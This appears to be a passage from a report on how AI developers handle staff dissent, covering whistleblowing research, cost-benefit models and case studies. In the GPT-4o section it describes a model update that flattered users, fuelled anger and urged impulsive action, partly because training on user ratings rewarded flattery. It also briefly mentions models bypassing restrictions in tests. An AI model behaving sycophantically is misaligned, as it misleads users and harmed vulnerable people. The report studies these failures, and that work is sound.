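Here V is how often people challenge, b is the benefit of each challenge, and c sets how quickly the harm from challenges builds up. Performance peaks at V = b/(2c). With invented values of b = 6 and c = 1, three challenges a week are best and add 9 points to performance. One or five challenges add only 5 points, and seven leave the group worse off than none.

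A curve like this could also explain the weak average correlations between task conflict and team performance. If groups in the example were spread evenly between zero and six challenges a week, the linear correlation between challenge and performance would be zero, and a researcher who tested only for a straight-line relationship would conclude that dissent didn't matter.

Limited time is one likely reason for the downward slope. In *Boundaries of Citizenship Behavior*, Rubin, Dierdorff and Bachrach (2013) proposed a curved relationship between employees' voluntary contributions and how well they perform their own tasks, partly because attention is limited. Ellington, Dierdorff and Rubin (2014) pursued the same idea in a study of 366 employees, but they studied helping colleagues, which seldom annoys a manager the way a challenge does.

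The peak may be in different places in different organisations. *Dynastic Cycle* (Zaini, Saeed and colleagues, 2014) describes Jeffrey Kassing's view that a very tolerant organisation can receive more dissent than it can handle, while an intolerant one loses useful feedback. The paper distinguishes between dismissing dissent, ignoring it and processing it, which means following it up or taking some tangible step. An organisation may ignore dissent because it has too much to process.

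If staff at an AI developer raise ten concerns a month and reviewers can handle eight, 24 concerns will be waiting after a year. The company could clear the backlog by telling staff to raise fewer concerns or by hiring another reviewer, but only hiring would preserve the information staff provide. The point at which dissent becomes harmful may therefore depend as much on the company's capacity to review it as on its staff.

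In a computer simulation of universities by Zaini and colleagues, growth improved performance at first but later made management less responsive, even when management had started out highly tolerant of dissent. The simulation reflects their assumptions, not the records of real universities. Still, AI developers have grown very quickly, and a chief executive who answered every objection from 50 employees might be unable to do so for 5,000.

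A curve fitted to other workplaces cannot show the right number of objections for an AI developer. Poorly run groups may attract more challenges, which would bend the curve downwards even if the challenges did no harm. The curve also describes performance at a group's ordinary work, and a group that stops a dangerous launch may perform badly by that measure because it stopped the launch.

### What the dissenter pays

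The harms to dissenters rarely appear in the company's accounts. Many are small and hard to prove, such as lower performance ratings, but some dissenters lose their jobs.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied employees who had exposed alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee claimed to have been fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. These cases are close to the worst, because the employees accused their employers of serious fraud and the accusations became public. A tester who asks for another week of testing can expect a much milder response.

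Money is a larger part of what dissenters can lose at AI developers than in most jobs, because of unvested equity. Even without equity, someone who earns $300,000 a year and spends six months looking for work loses $150,000 in salary.

The effect on health is less clear. The burnout research suggests that people who speak up at work are, on average, slightly better off than those who don't, and that silence is the more worrying sign. But most people in those studies were making ordinary suggestions and complaints, so their experience is a poor guide to that of someone who spends a year in a dispute with a former employer. For an employee with a serious concern, speaking up and staying silent may both be bad for their health.

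Some of what a dissenter loses goes to somebody else. When an employee forfeits $2 million of equity, the other shareholders own slightly more of the company, so society as a whole is no poorer. But nobody gains from a dissenter's months of unemployment or damaged health. An employer that looks only at its own accounts might see a well-paid dissenter's departure as a saving.

### When reviewing concerns pays

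If reviewing one concern properly takes 40 staff hours and one concern in 50 is serious, the company must spend 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, to find one serious problem. If an hour of staff time costs $250, that is $500,000.

Reviewing concerns pays if

s × f × L > h × w

The cost of reviewing a staff concern is the hours the review takes multiplied by the hourly cost. The expected benefit is the share of concerns that are serious, multiplied by the chance that reviewing a serious concern leads to a fix and by the loss that the fix avoids. Suppose a review costs $10,000, 2% of concerns are serious, and reviewing a serious concern always leads to a fix. Reviews then save more than they cost if each fix avoids a loss of more than $500,000 on average. All of these assumptions are invented, and the threshold changes with them.

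| Situation | The avoided loss must be more than |
|---|---|
| Starting example | $500,000 |
| Only half of the serious concerns lead to a fix | $1 million |
| One false alarm in every 50 concerns also delays a launch by a week | $1 million |
| Only one concern in 500 is serious | $5 million |
| A two-hour first look safely dismisses 40 of every 50 concerns | $125,000 |

L is an average over serious concerns, many of which would never have led to an accident. If a serious flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing one, the reviews in the starting example are justified only if the accident would cost more than $5 million. That is still modest for a company whose products have millions of users.

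The first look seems worthwhile only if it is accurate. It saves $375,000 for every 50 concerns. But if it dismisses half of the serious ones, and each of those would have cost $10 million, the company loses an average of $5 million to save $375,000. A reviewer might therefore dismiss only the concerns they can confidently explain and forward anything puzzling.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of listening. Reviewers may learn something useful from a concern that turns out to be mistaken, and employees who get a serious answer may be more willing to report the next problem or less likely to resign. If the 50 reviews also persuaded one researcher to stay, the savings could cover a quarter of the reviews' cost or all of it, depending on which replacement estimate cited by Dirrler and Podruzsik is used.

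### When other people bear the loss

So far the company has both paid for the reviews and suffered the loss. Now suppose the one serious concern is about a flaw that would do $20 million of harm, mostly to people who have never bought anything from the company. The flaw would cost the company $200,000 in refunds and repairs. The 50 reviews would cost $500,000, so listening would leave the company $300,000 worse off, even though society as a whole would be $19.5 million better off.

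The reviews would pay for themselves only if the company bore at least 2.5 percent of the harm. Lawsuits, fines and angry customers can raise its share well above that. These pressures are most effective when victims can show what harmed them, but someone defrauded with the help of an AI model may never learn which model was used.

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, which limits how much of the largest disasters' cost the company bears. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and reviewing a concern would remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Removing that risk is worth $1 million to society, twice the cost of the 50 reviews needed to find it, but at most $100,000 to shareholders. If the disaster were ten times larger, preventing it would be worth ten times as much to society, but the limit for shareholders would still be $100,000.

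If a model would help doctors or scientists, delaying it needlessly for a month also harms people outside the company, and a fair calculation has to include them. Executives care about more than shareholders. Many say they fear what AI could do, and a large enough disaster would harm them and their families. But an executive who wants to spend $500,000 to save the company $200,000 has to justify it to investors, and perhaps to colleagues who think a rival would not spend the money.

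The same difference affects which concerns a company takes seriously. A model that insults a celebrity may badly embarrass its developer while doing little harm. If a model makes fraud slightly easier, it may do much more harm without anyone connecting that harm to the developer. A manager who ranks concerns by how much they could damage the company would have reviewers look into the insult first.

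Most research on silence measures harm to the organisation or its staff, such as resignations, burnout, lost effort and weaker team performance. Those measures were reasonable for Versity, because the founders who kept quiet lost their own company. With AI developers, the main worry is harm to other people. A developer could correctly find that silence does it very little harm by all of these measures while still imposing enormous risks on the public.

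## Whether complaints and silence predict misconduct

A developer's own accounts may show little of the harm it risks doing to other people, so an outsider might look at its employees' complaints. To interpret the number of complaints, the outsider has to know how readily the staff complain. A company may have few complaints because it has few problems or because its employees are frightened, and it may have many because it is careless or just good at getting people to speak.

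### How much one complaint proves

Bayes' rule is a way to revise a probability given new evidence. It combines how likely a claim seemed beforehand with how often the evidence appears when the claim is true and how often it appears when the claim is false. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose 20 percent of AI developers have unsafe practices. In a receptive company, the probability that staff complain is 0.8 if practices are unsafe and 0.3 if they are safe, since people also complain about things that turn out to be harmless. In a company that silences dissent, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05. Among 100 companies of each kind, an observer would find the following.

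| | Receptive companies | Silencing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with a complaint | 16 | 4 |
| Safe, with a complaint | 24 | 4 |
| Unsafe, without a complaint | 4 | 16 |
| Safe, without a complaint | 56 | 76 |
| Chance of unsafe practice after a complaint | 40% (16 of 40) | 50% (4 of 8) |
| Chance of unsafe practice after no complaint | 7% (4 of 60) | 17% (16 of 92) |

Written as a formula, the calculation for a complaint at a receptive company is

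P(unsafe, given a complaint) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

The fraction is the share of companies that are unsafe and have a complaint, divided by the share of all companies that have a complaint.

If nobody complains at a receptive company, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent. At a silencing company it falls only to about 17 percent, so the observer learns almost nothing. A complaint is a somewhat worse sign at the silencing company, because an employee there is four times as likely to complain when practices are unsafe as when they are safe, compared with 2.7 times at the receptive company.

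An observer who thinks a developer is equally likely to be receptive to criticism or to punish critics should put the chance of misconduct at 42 percent after a complaint and 13 percent after none. If a receptive developer starts to punish critics and the complaints stop, an observer who still thinks it is receptive will put the chance at 7 percent when it is 17 percent.

The example assumes that receptive and silencing companies are equally likely to be unsafe, an assumption that people who worry about silencing dissent reject. If instead 10 percent of receptive companies and 30 percent of silencing ones are unsafe, a receptive company with a complaint has a 23 percent chance of being unsafe, while a silencing company without one has a 27 percent chance. The observer should then worry more about the silencing company.

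### When the accused can threaten the witness

The probabilities in the example are fixed, but in practice they depend on what happens after a complaint. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem as a game between a principal who wants to stop misconduct, an agent who may commit it, and a monitor who sees what the agent does and can report it. At an AI developer, these could be the board, the launch manager and the tester. The board cannot verify what the tester reports, and the manager can threaten to retaliate against the tester if the board steps in.

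Suppose the board investigates only when the tester complains. The manager can then infer from any investigation that the tester complained, and only has to let it be known that an investigation would end the tester's career. If the tester believes this and keeps quiet, there is no investigation, and the manager never has to carry out the threat. The board receives no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

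Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore argue that a principal who reacts too strongly to reports will stop receiving them. The board should sometimes investigate without a complaint, and should not investigate after every complaint. Suppose it investigates in 30 percent of the months with a complaint and 20 percent of the months without one, and the tester complains in half of all months. A manager who sees an investigation can then be only 60 percent sure that the tester complained that month. The threat is also harder to maintain, because in a fifth of the months when the tester stays silent, the manager must either punish someone who did as they were told or show everyone that the threat was empty.

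They advise getting people to complain first, then stepping up enforcement without letting each intervention reveal more about who complained. In the invented case, the board could double both rates, to 60 and 40 percent. This would catch more misconduct, and an investigation would still leave the manager 60 percent sure.

This advice is hard to follow when the complaint is about a possible disaster. If a board hears that a model may be about to escape its containment, it can't decide by chance whether to investigate. It could still protect the tester who complained by auditing launches so often that one more audit doesn't stand out. Even that will fail if only one person knew about the flaw, because the manager will be able to tell from the auditors' questions who complained.

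Trends in complaints are also harder to interpret under the model, because a fall in complaints after a board gets tougher may mean that managers are behaving better or that they are targeting their threats more effectively.

Employees may never learn enough to complain. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by accounting researchers Zheng and Lin Nan. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to outsiders. If the reward for reporting is too large, the manager may not tell the worker. Whistleblowing then falls even though nobody has threatened anyone, and the defect may remain.

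### Three signals

Researchers have tested whether complaints and silence predict misconduct, but they have measured different things, all of which people often call "speaking up". An observer of an AI developer might see any of the following.

| Signal | Example |
|---|---|
| The number of reports | Testers filed 40 safety concerns this year. |
| What employees say | Anonymous reviewers write that managers rush every launch. |
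| How the company treats reports | Reviewers examined 35 of the 40 concerns, and the people who raised them have kept their jobs and their projects. |

A company can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, its testers might file 40 concerns that nobody reads, then describe the experience bitterly in a survey.

### The number of reports

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest test, analysed nearly two million internal hotline reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these hotline systems. US law has required publicly traded companies to have a system for reporting accounting concerns since 2002. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were smaller.

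If reports simply tracked misconduct, an observer would expect the opposite. For example, one company might have 100 problems, of which staff report 10, while another has 50 problems, of which staff report 20. The second company has half as many problems but twice as many reports, and its managers know about 40 percent of its problems rather than 10 percent.

Stubben and Welch gave the size of the effect in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft covering over 900 companies. They compared companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that only a sixth of companies exceed. The heavier user had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9 percent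 and 20.4 percent.

So where an average company had 100 lawsuits over three years, the heavier user would have about 93. That difference might be useful to an insurer with a thousand clients, but not to someone judging one company, since chance can easily add or remove seven lawsuits. The draft's measure of hotline "use" also included how much detail people gave and how often managers opened the reports, according to the Harvard Business Review article by Stubben and Welch (2018). Some of the benefit may therefore come from managers reading reports rather than from employees filing them.

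Companies that used their hotlines heavily also tended to be older and more profitable, while those with weak governance and signs of manipulated earnings used theirs less. Stubben and Welch adjusted for related characteristics, but nobody can adjust for everything that makes a company well run. Fast-growing companies also used their hotlines less, and the AI developers have grown extremely fast. Such a company might receive few reports because its reporting system has not kept up with hiring.

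Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of misconduct too. An employee who reports harassment internally and gets an apology and a transfer has less reason to sue, so a hotline could reduce lawsuits without reducing harassment. Nearly 55 percent of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, while only 8.1 percent were about workplace safety and 0.7 percent about accounting. A tester's fear that a model could help someone make a weapon would fit poorly into any of these categories.

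*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) provides somewhat better evidence that complaints reduce misconduct, using US government records of whistleblower cases. For at least two years after an employee made allegations, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than comparison companies. The comparison companies help to rule out a general improvement across the economy. But employees may complain when misconduct is at its worst, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway. If Wilde is right about the cause, a complaint is evidence of past misconduct but also makes future misconduct less likely, so complaints are harder to use for prediction.

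Research in hospitals helps explain why counts mislead. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected units with better leaders to make fewer drug errors. Investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using patient charts, daily visits and confidential staff reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit. Units with better-rated nurse managers had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

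Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The best evidence was that errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with how well the manager coached staff, while errors that also appeared in the charts, which staff could less easily hide, correlated at only 0.31. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial".

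Edmondson did not show that open teams are safer, though people often retell this study as proof that they are. The investigators could count only the errors they detected, and Edmondson acknowledged that nobody could separate these from the errors people actually made. The well-led units may have made fewer errors, the same number or more. The sample is also very small. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.74 from eight units is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.95, and chance could have produced the gap between 0.79 and 0.31.

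*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) used a far larger sample of 5.9 million incident reports from 148 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. It compared the trusts' reporting rates with other measures for 2011. Reporting rates had almost no correlation (−0.01) with death rates adjusted for how ill patients were, and no significant relationship with patient satisfaction.

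Reporting rates were higher where more staff said the trust encouraged reports (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where more said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). They were not significantly correlated with whether staff had recently seen an incident (0.09). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the number of reports is a better indicator of willingness to report than of the number of incidents.

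Howell and colleagues advise against judging a hospital's safety by its reporting rate, as English regulators were doing at the time. Their abstract also states that trusts with more reports had fewer legal claims, but in their detailed results that link was not statistically significant, and trusts with more claims per bed reported more incidents that harmed patients. Reporting was generally not linked to mortality, except that reports of deaths were slightly more common where the adjusted death rate was higher. Staff have less choice about whether to report a death than a near miss, so a count of events that are hard to hide may be more informative.

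Who receives the report also matters. Stubben and Welch found no sign that companies with busy internal hotlines had more complaints to regulators, and they cite research by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal in which external whistleblowing was associated with more lawsuits later and worse performance. An employee who goes to a regulator has often tried the company first, or has seen how it treats people who do. A combined count of internal and external complaints may therefore mix a good sign with a bad one.

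Even where the number of reports is informative, it would probably stop being so once somebody made it a target. Stubben and Welch heard from compliance officers that many executives had a goal of zero reports, which a company can reach by never mentioning the hotline. Stubben and Welch also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30 percent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. Rewarding high numbers would also fail. An AI developer with 2,000 employees could ask each to file one small concern a month and announce 24,000 reports a year, but its reviewers would then have trouble finding the serious ones.

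### What employees say

The content of employees' comments has a better record of predicting misconduct. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2022) used anonymous reviews of employers from the website Glassdoor. The sample covered more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*.

Campbell and Shang looked for words that were more common in reviews of companies that later committed violations than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They combined the counts of those words into a score for each company, then tested whether the score could predict violations they had not used to build it. This test matters because, among thousands of words, some will match past violations by luck and be useless for predicting new ones.

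Good Jobs First, whose database of corporate violations Campbell and Shang used, quotes some of the words from *The Wall Street Journal*, including "bureaucracy", "favoritism", "harass", "hostile" and "strict". None of them is an accusation of a crime. Employees were mostly describing what their workplace was like, and misconduct seems more likely in some workplaces than in others.

The scores improved Campbell and Shang's predictions even when those predictions already used a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage, past violations and overall Glassdoor rating. The scores rose before violations and fell while the authorities were enforcing the law. They also predicted employees' later whistleblower complaints, and were most useful over longer periods and for companies with little history of misconduct. This last finding is encouraging for anyone judging an AI developer, because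 a young company has little history to examine.

A score can help predict misconduct across many companies and still be too unreliable for judging one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 companies are committing serious misconduct, and that a score flags 12 of those 20 and a tenth of the other 980. Only 11 percent of the 110 flagged companies are guilty. A regulator could sensibly inspect those 110 first, but a journalist who accused one of them would usually be wrong. Any warning about a rare event will have this problem unless it produces very few false alarms.

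Two other studies of Glassdoor used the star ratings instead of the words. In *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yuqing Zhou and Christos Makridis found that ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations while financial misconduct was under way and by 0.32 after it became public. The first drop was concentrated among older employees, those working in the company's headquarters state, and those more likely to be managers. These are the people most likely to know about misconduct before it is announced, which makes it more believable that they were reacting to it.

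Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017), in *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, combined ratings into 14,282 firm-years, each covering one company in one year. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting*, they report that low ratings in the year of a fraud and the year before it predicted shareholder lawsuits and action by the US financial regulator. Ratings in the year after the fraud did not predict the regulator's action. They suggest that managers struggling to meet a financial target first put pressure on their staff, which makes the staff unhappy, and then falsify the accounts if the pressure isn't enough.

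If they are right, employees' unhappiness can come before the harm by about a year. In much other research of this kind, the warning comes only before the public finds out about the harm. An authority may penalise a company years after the misconduct began, so reviews that predict a penalty may describe misconduct already under way. This would still help a regulator stop it sooner. But if an AI model could do irreversible harm on the day of its release, a warning after the release is too late.

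None of these three studies shows that staff unhappiness causes misconduct, but it can predict misconduct without causing it. Pressure to meet targets, for example, may cause both. At an AI developer, a rival's launch could create similar pressure, and staff might complain about exhaustion and impossible deadlines long before anyone identifies a specific hazard. But staff might make the same complaints at a company that works them very hard and still tests its models well.

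Workers answer more direct questions in surveys than on a review website. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed workers at 63 US nuclear sites, covering 97 percent of the country's plants, and received 2,876 responses. The survey measured safety culture, meaning the beliefs, values and attitudes about safety that people in an organisation share. The researchers compared each site's average score with records of its performance at the time and a year later, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspectors' findings, human errors and injuries. The scores had statistically significant correlations with several of these measures.

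Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the US nuclear regulator and an industry body, avoided one common weakness, because the workers who rated a plant's culture did not also rate its performance. The measures of culture and performance still overlap a little, because inspectors who find a fault can also record that it reflects a wider problem, such as poor handling of known faults or a workplace where people hesitate to raise concerns. An inspector who thinks badly of a plant's culture may be more likely to do so.

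Measuring performance a year after the survey is not enough to show that culture changed first. A plant with many faults this year will probably have many next year, and a recent unplanned shutdown may lead workers to give their plant a lower score. To show that the survey gives an early warning, researchers would have to find that it predicts a change in performance that the plant's past record does not.

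Morrow and colleagues reported that earlier studies following groups over time had mixed results. Meta-analyses had found correlations between −0.22 and −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries, meaning that groups with better scores tended to have fewer. But in a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin, a group's shared view of safety predicted how motivated its members were to work safely, which in turn predicted how safely they behaved. Unsafe behaviour predicted accidents the following year, but the group's shared view of safety did not.

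A more recent comparison has similar limits. In 2023 EFCOG, an association of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, published a guide that matched safety culture surveys with performance data at one contractor. EFCOG reported statistically significant correlations but did not investigate what caused them.

Both reviews and surveys would be vulnerable to distortion if a company's reputation or licence depended on them. A company can urge contented employees to post reviews, and the public relations adviser Stephen Waddington, who wrote the Wadds article, is suspicious of any employer with a perfect Glassdoor score. Campbell and Shang's method is harder to manipulate because nobody would guess all the words that matter, but if investors began to use the score, companies would soon hire someone to identify those words. Employees who own company shares might, without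 being asked, answer a survey more favourably if they knew the results would become public.

### How a company treats reports

How a company responds to an employee's report comes closest to receptiveness, but none of the tests above isolates that response. Stubben and Welch counted how often managers opened reports, which doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problems. In Howell and colleagues' data, trusts where more staff said they heard about changes made after incidents also received more reports (a correlation of 0.20), but that is an association with reporting, not with safety.

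Two frequently cited cases come from the nuclear industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an American advocacy group, argues that ignoring workers or retaliating against them led to severe safety problems at several plants, notably Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio. The group picked these cases already knowing how workers were treated and what safety problems followed, so we can't tell from them how many plants treated workers just as badly and had no severe problem.

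Retaliation can also come too late to be a warning, because a company can punish critics only after they speak up. An absence of retaliation is as ambiguous as an absence of complaints, because a company never has to carry out a threat that keeps employees quiet. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity. An observer who sees no retaliation therefore needs to check whether any employees have raised unwelcome concerns.

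Routine cases can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer receives 40 concerns, deals with 39 of them quickly and ignores the one that would have delayed a launch. Its 97.5 percent record looks excellent, but most of the 39 were easy to fix, so they are weak evidence of what the company does when acting on a concern would hurt its business. One case where it delayed a valuable launch because a junior tester objected would be better evidence than all 39.

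None of this evidence shows that treating reports well makes a company safer, because a company with enough money and time may find it easy both to treat reports well and to operate safely.

How hard this signal is to fake depends on what observers look at. Regulators and lawmakers encourage companies to have hotlines, so having one reveals very little. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) investigated hotlines in the field because so little was known about whether they worked as intended. An outsider can similarly test a reporting channel instead of reading the policy that describes it. Good treatment of reports would be even harder to fake if the outsider could choose closed cases at random and talk privately to the people who raised them. To look good, the company would have to actually treat every critic well, since the outsider could pick any case.

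Making the treatment of staff a target can even do good, as it did at the Chinese car factory where workers' ratings counted towards their managers' performance scores. The managers could not write the ratings themselves, and they had little to lose by being more encouraging. Delaying a launch is a much bigger sacrifice, and a manager who wants good ratings from testers might refuse to do it but be kind to them in every other way.

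### Why AI developers are too few for these tests

Stubben and Welch studied more than 1,000 companies. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and no statistical method can make up for so small a sample. The smaller the sample, the stronger a correlation has to be before researchers can distinguish it from chance by the usual standard.

| Sample | Smallest correlation that would be statistically significant |
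|---|---|
| 63 nuclear sites | 0.25 |
| 13 offshore oil and gas installations | 0.55 |
| 6 AI developers | 0.81 |

The 13 offshore installations come from a 2003 study by Kathryn Mearns and colleagues, which Morrow and colleagues discuss. Installations where workers rated safety more highly tended to have fewer accidents, but the correlations were not statistically significant. With only six AI developers, a correlation would be much harder to detect. In other industries, the correlations between safety culture and accidents are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and researchers would need about 85 companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

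Collecting data for longer would be of limited help. Suppose each of six developers has a 2 percent chance of a disaster every year. The chance that none has one in five years is 55 percent (0.98³⁰), so researchers would probably have no disasters to predict. If one did occur, they could only compare that company with five others that differed from it in dozens of ways. Developers also change so quickly that a five-year-old survey may describe a company with a tenth of its current staff and different managers.

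The six companies are not independent of each other either. Researchers move between them, they use similar methods, and one company's launch puts pressure on the rest. If a new rival made all six rush their testing in the same year, complaints and accidents might rise together at every company. That would be closer to one confirmation of a link between complaints and accidents than to six.

Nuclear researchers also have few accidents to study, so they study smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns, that happen more often and may indicate that a plant is getting worse. AI developers have smaller events too, including models that bypass restrictions in tests and safeguards that users break within a day of a launch. Researchers could compare companies by these events only if the companies defined them the same way and looked for them equally hard. Otherwise the developer that tests its models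 most thoroughly would record the most incidents, for the same reason that Edmondson's best-led hospital units recorded the most errors.

A large developer might have enough teams to compare, as Edmondson compared hospital units. With 60 teams, researchers could test whether those that raise fewer concerns later have more faults in their work, counting only faults found by people outside the team. But the developer would have to give the researchers access, and a company that silences its staff seems the least likely to agree. Outsiders studying such a company would have to rely on evidence from other industries, where the typical report is about a colleague's behaviour and the typical violation breaks an existing law. Those cases are not very similar to that of a tester who objects to a dangerous but legal launch.

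## Staff warnings about specific AI products and incidents

A few public cases are more like that tester's. In each, employees of an AI developer objected to something specific, and outsiders later learned what they had said and what happened next. These cases are useful only if the objection came before the incident, since after an accident almost anyone can remember having been uneasy. The three cases with the best evidence of a prior warning all come from OpenAI. That may have as much to do with how closely journalists watch the company and how readily its staff talk to them as with how it treats dissent.

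### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential."

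OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the company launched a new version of its model, reviews the company's pre-launch checks. Automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test comparing a small number of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it "felt" slightly off. Managers had to choose between the test results and the staff's impressions. They chose to launch, a decision OpenAI described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

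Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, as some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Staff described a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and too effusive in its approval of users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

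Both accounts may be accurate if testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but gave vaguer formal feedback. A manager can't do much with "it feels off" just before a launch, but "it flatters people" suggests an obvious test of whether the model praises bad ideas. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Managers treated the users' reactions as evidence against the testers, but those reactions could hardly have settled the question, because people would prefer the new version whether it was better or just flattered them. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' liking for flattery probably influenced both the training and the test.

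An average can also hide harm to a small share of users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 users would include about seven of them, too few to change the overall result however badly the model affected them.

The testers' judgement also had less formal weight than a failed safety test. OpenAI's process allowed some tests to block a launch, mostly tests for harm by malicious users, but it did not treat a model's personality the same way. The company promised to change this and to block launches on testers' judgement even when the A/B results look good. Outsiders cannot easily check that promise, because a launch that testers stop may never be reported.

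If managers had listened, they would have spared users a few days of an unpleasant model, but perhaps not much more. The version they restored was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update was the default for about four days, so most of them were probably using other versions. Testers who judge each new version against the last one may miss a fault that both share.

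### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the user might become violent and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI closed the account. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school.

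OpenAI's stated reason for not reporting to the police at least concerned the evidence. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required before such a report (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI also told the *Journal* that it weighs users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

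Accounts differ on who decided not to tell the police. In thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint names the head of that team "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe the claim but lack first-hand knowledge of it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claim "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Fortune (2026) summarised the *Journal*'s report as if the dozen employees had decided not to alert anyone, in which case leaders would not have overruled them.

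If the lawsuits are right, people concerned with the company's image overrode trained investigators, whereas if Kwon is right, conscientious people applied a strict rule to a hard case. These accounts imply very different things about the company, but someone who knew only that OpenAI had rejected a staff warning could not tell which was true.

The employees who wanted to call the police may have seen the danger more clearly than their leaders, or they may often have wanted to call the police about users. OpenAI says that human reviewers escalate some flagged conversations and dismiss others as low risk, but there is no public figure for how many alarm reviewers as much as this one did. If there were 1,000 a year and one led to an attack, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who were not going to attack anyone. That might still be worth doing to save eight lives, but the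 decision looks easier than it is because the only such conversation the public has heard of preceded a massacre.

British Columbia is also suing OpenAI, and its attorney general says the company has refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without those conversations, outsiders can't judge how strong the employees' case was.

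It is also unclear what a report to the police would have achieved. They already knew the attacker, having visited the home several times over mental health concerns and at one point temporarily removed guns from it. A report about ChatGPT might have led them to act differently, or it might only have added to their existing records. Closing the account achieved little, because the attacker opened a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

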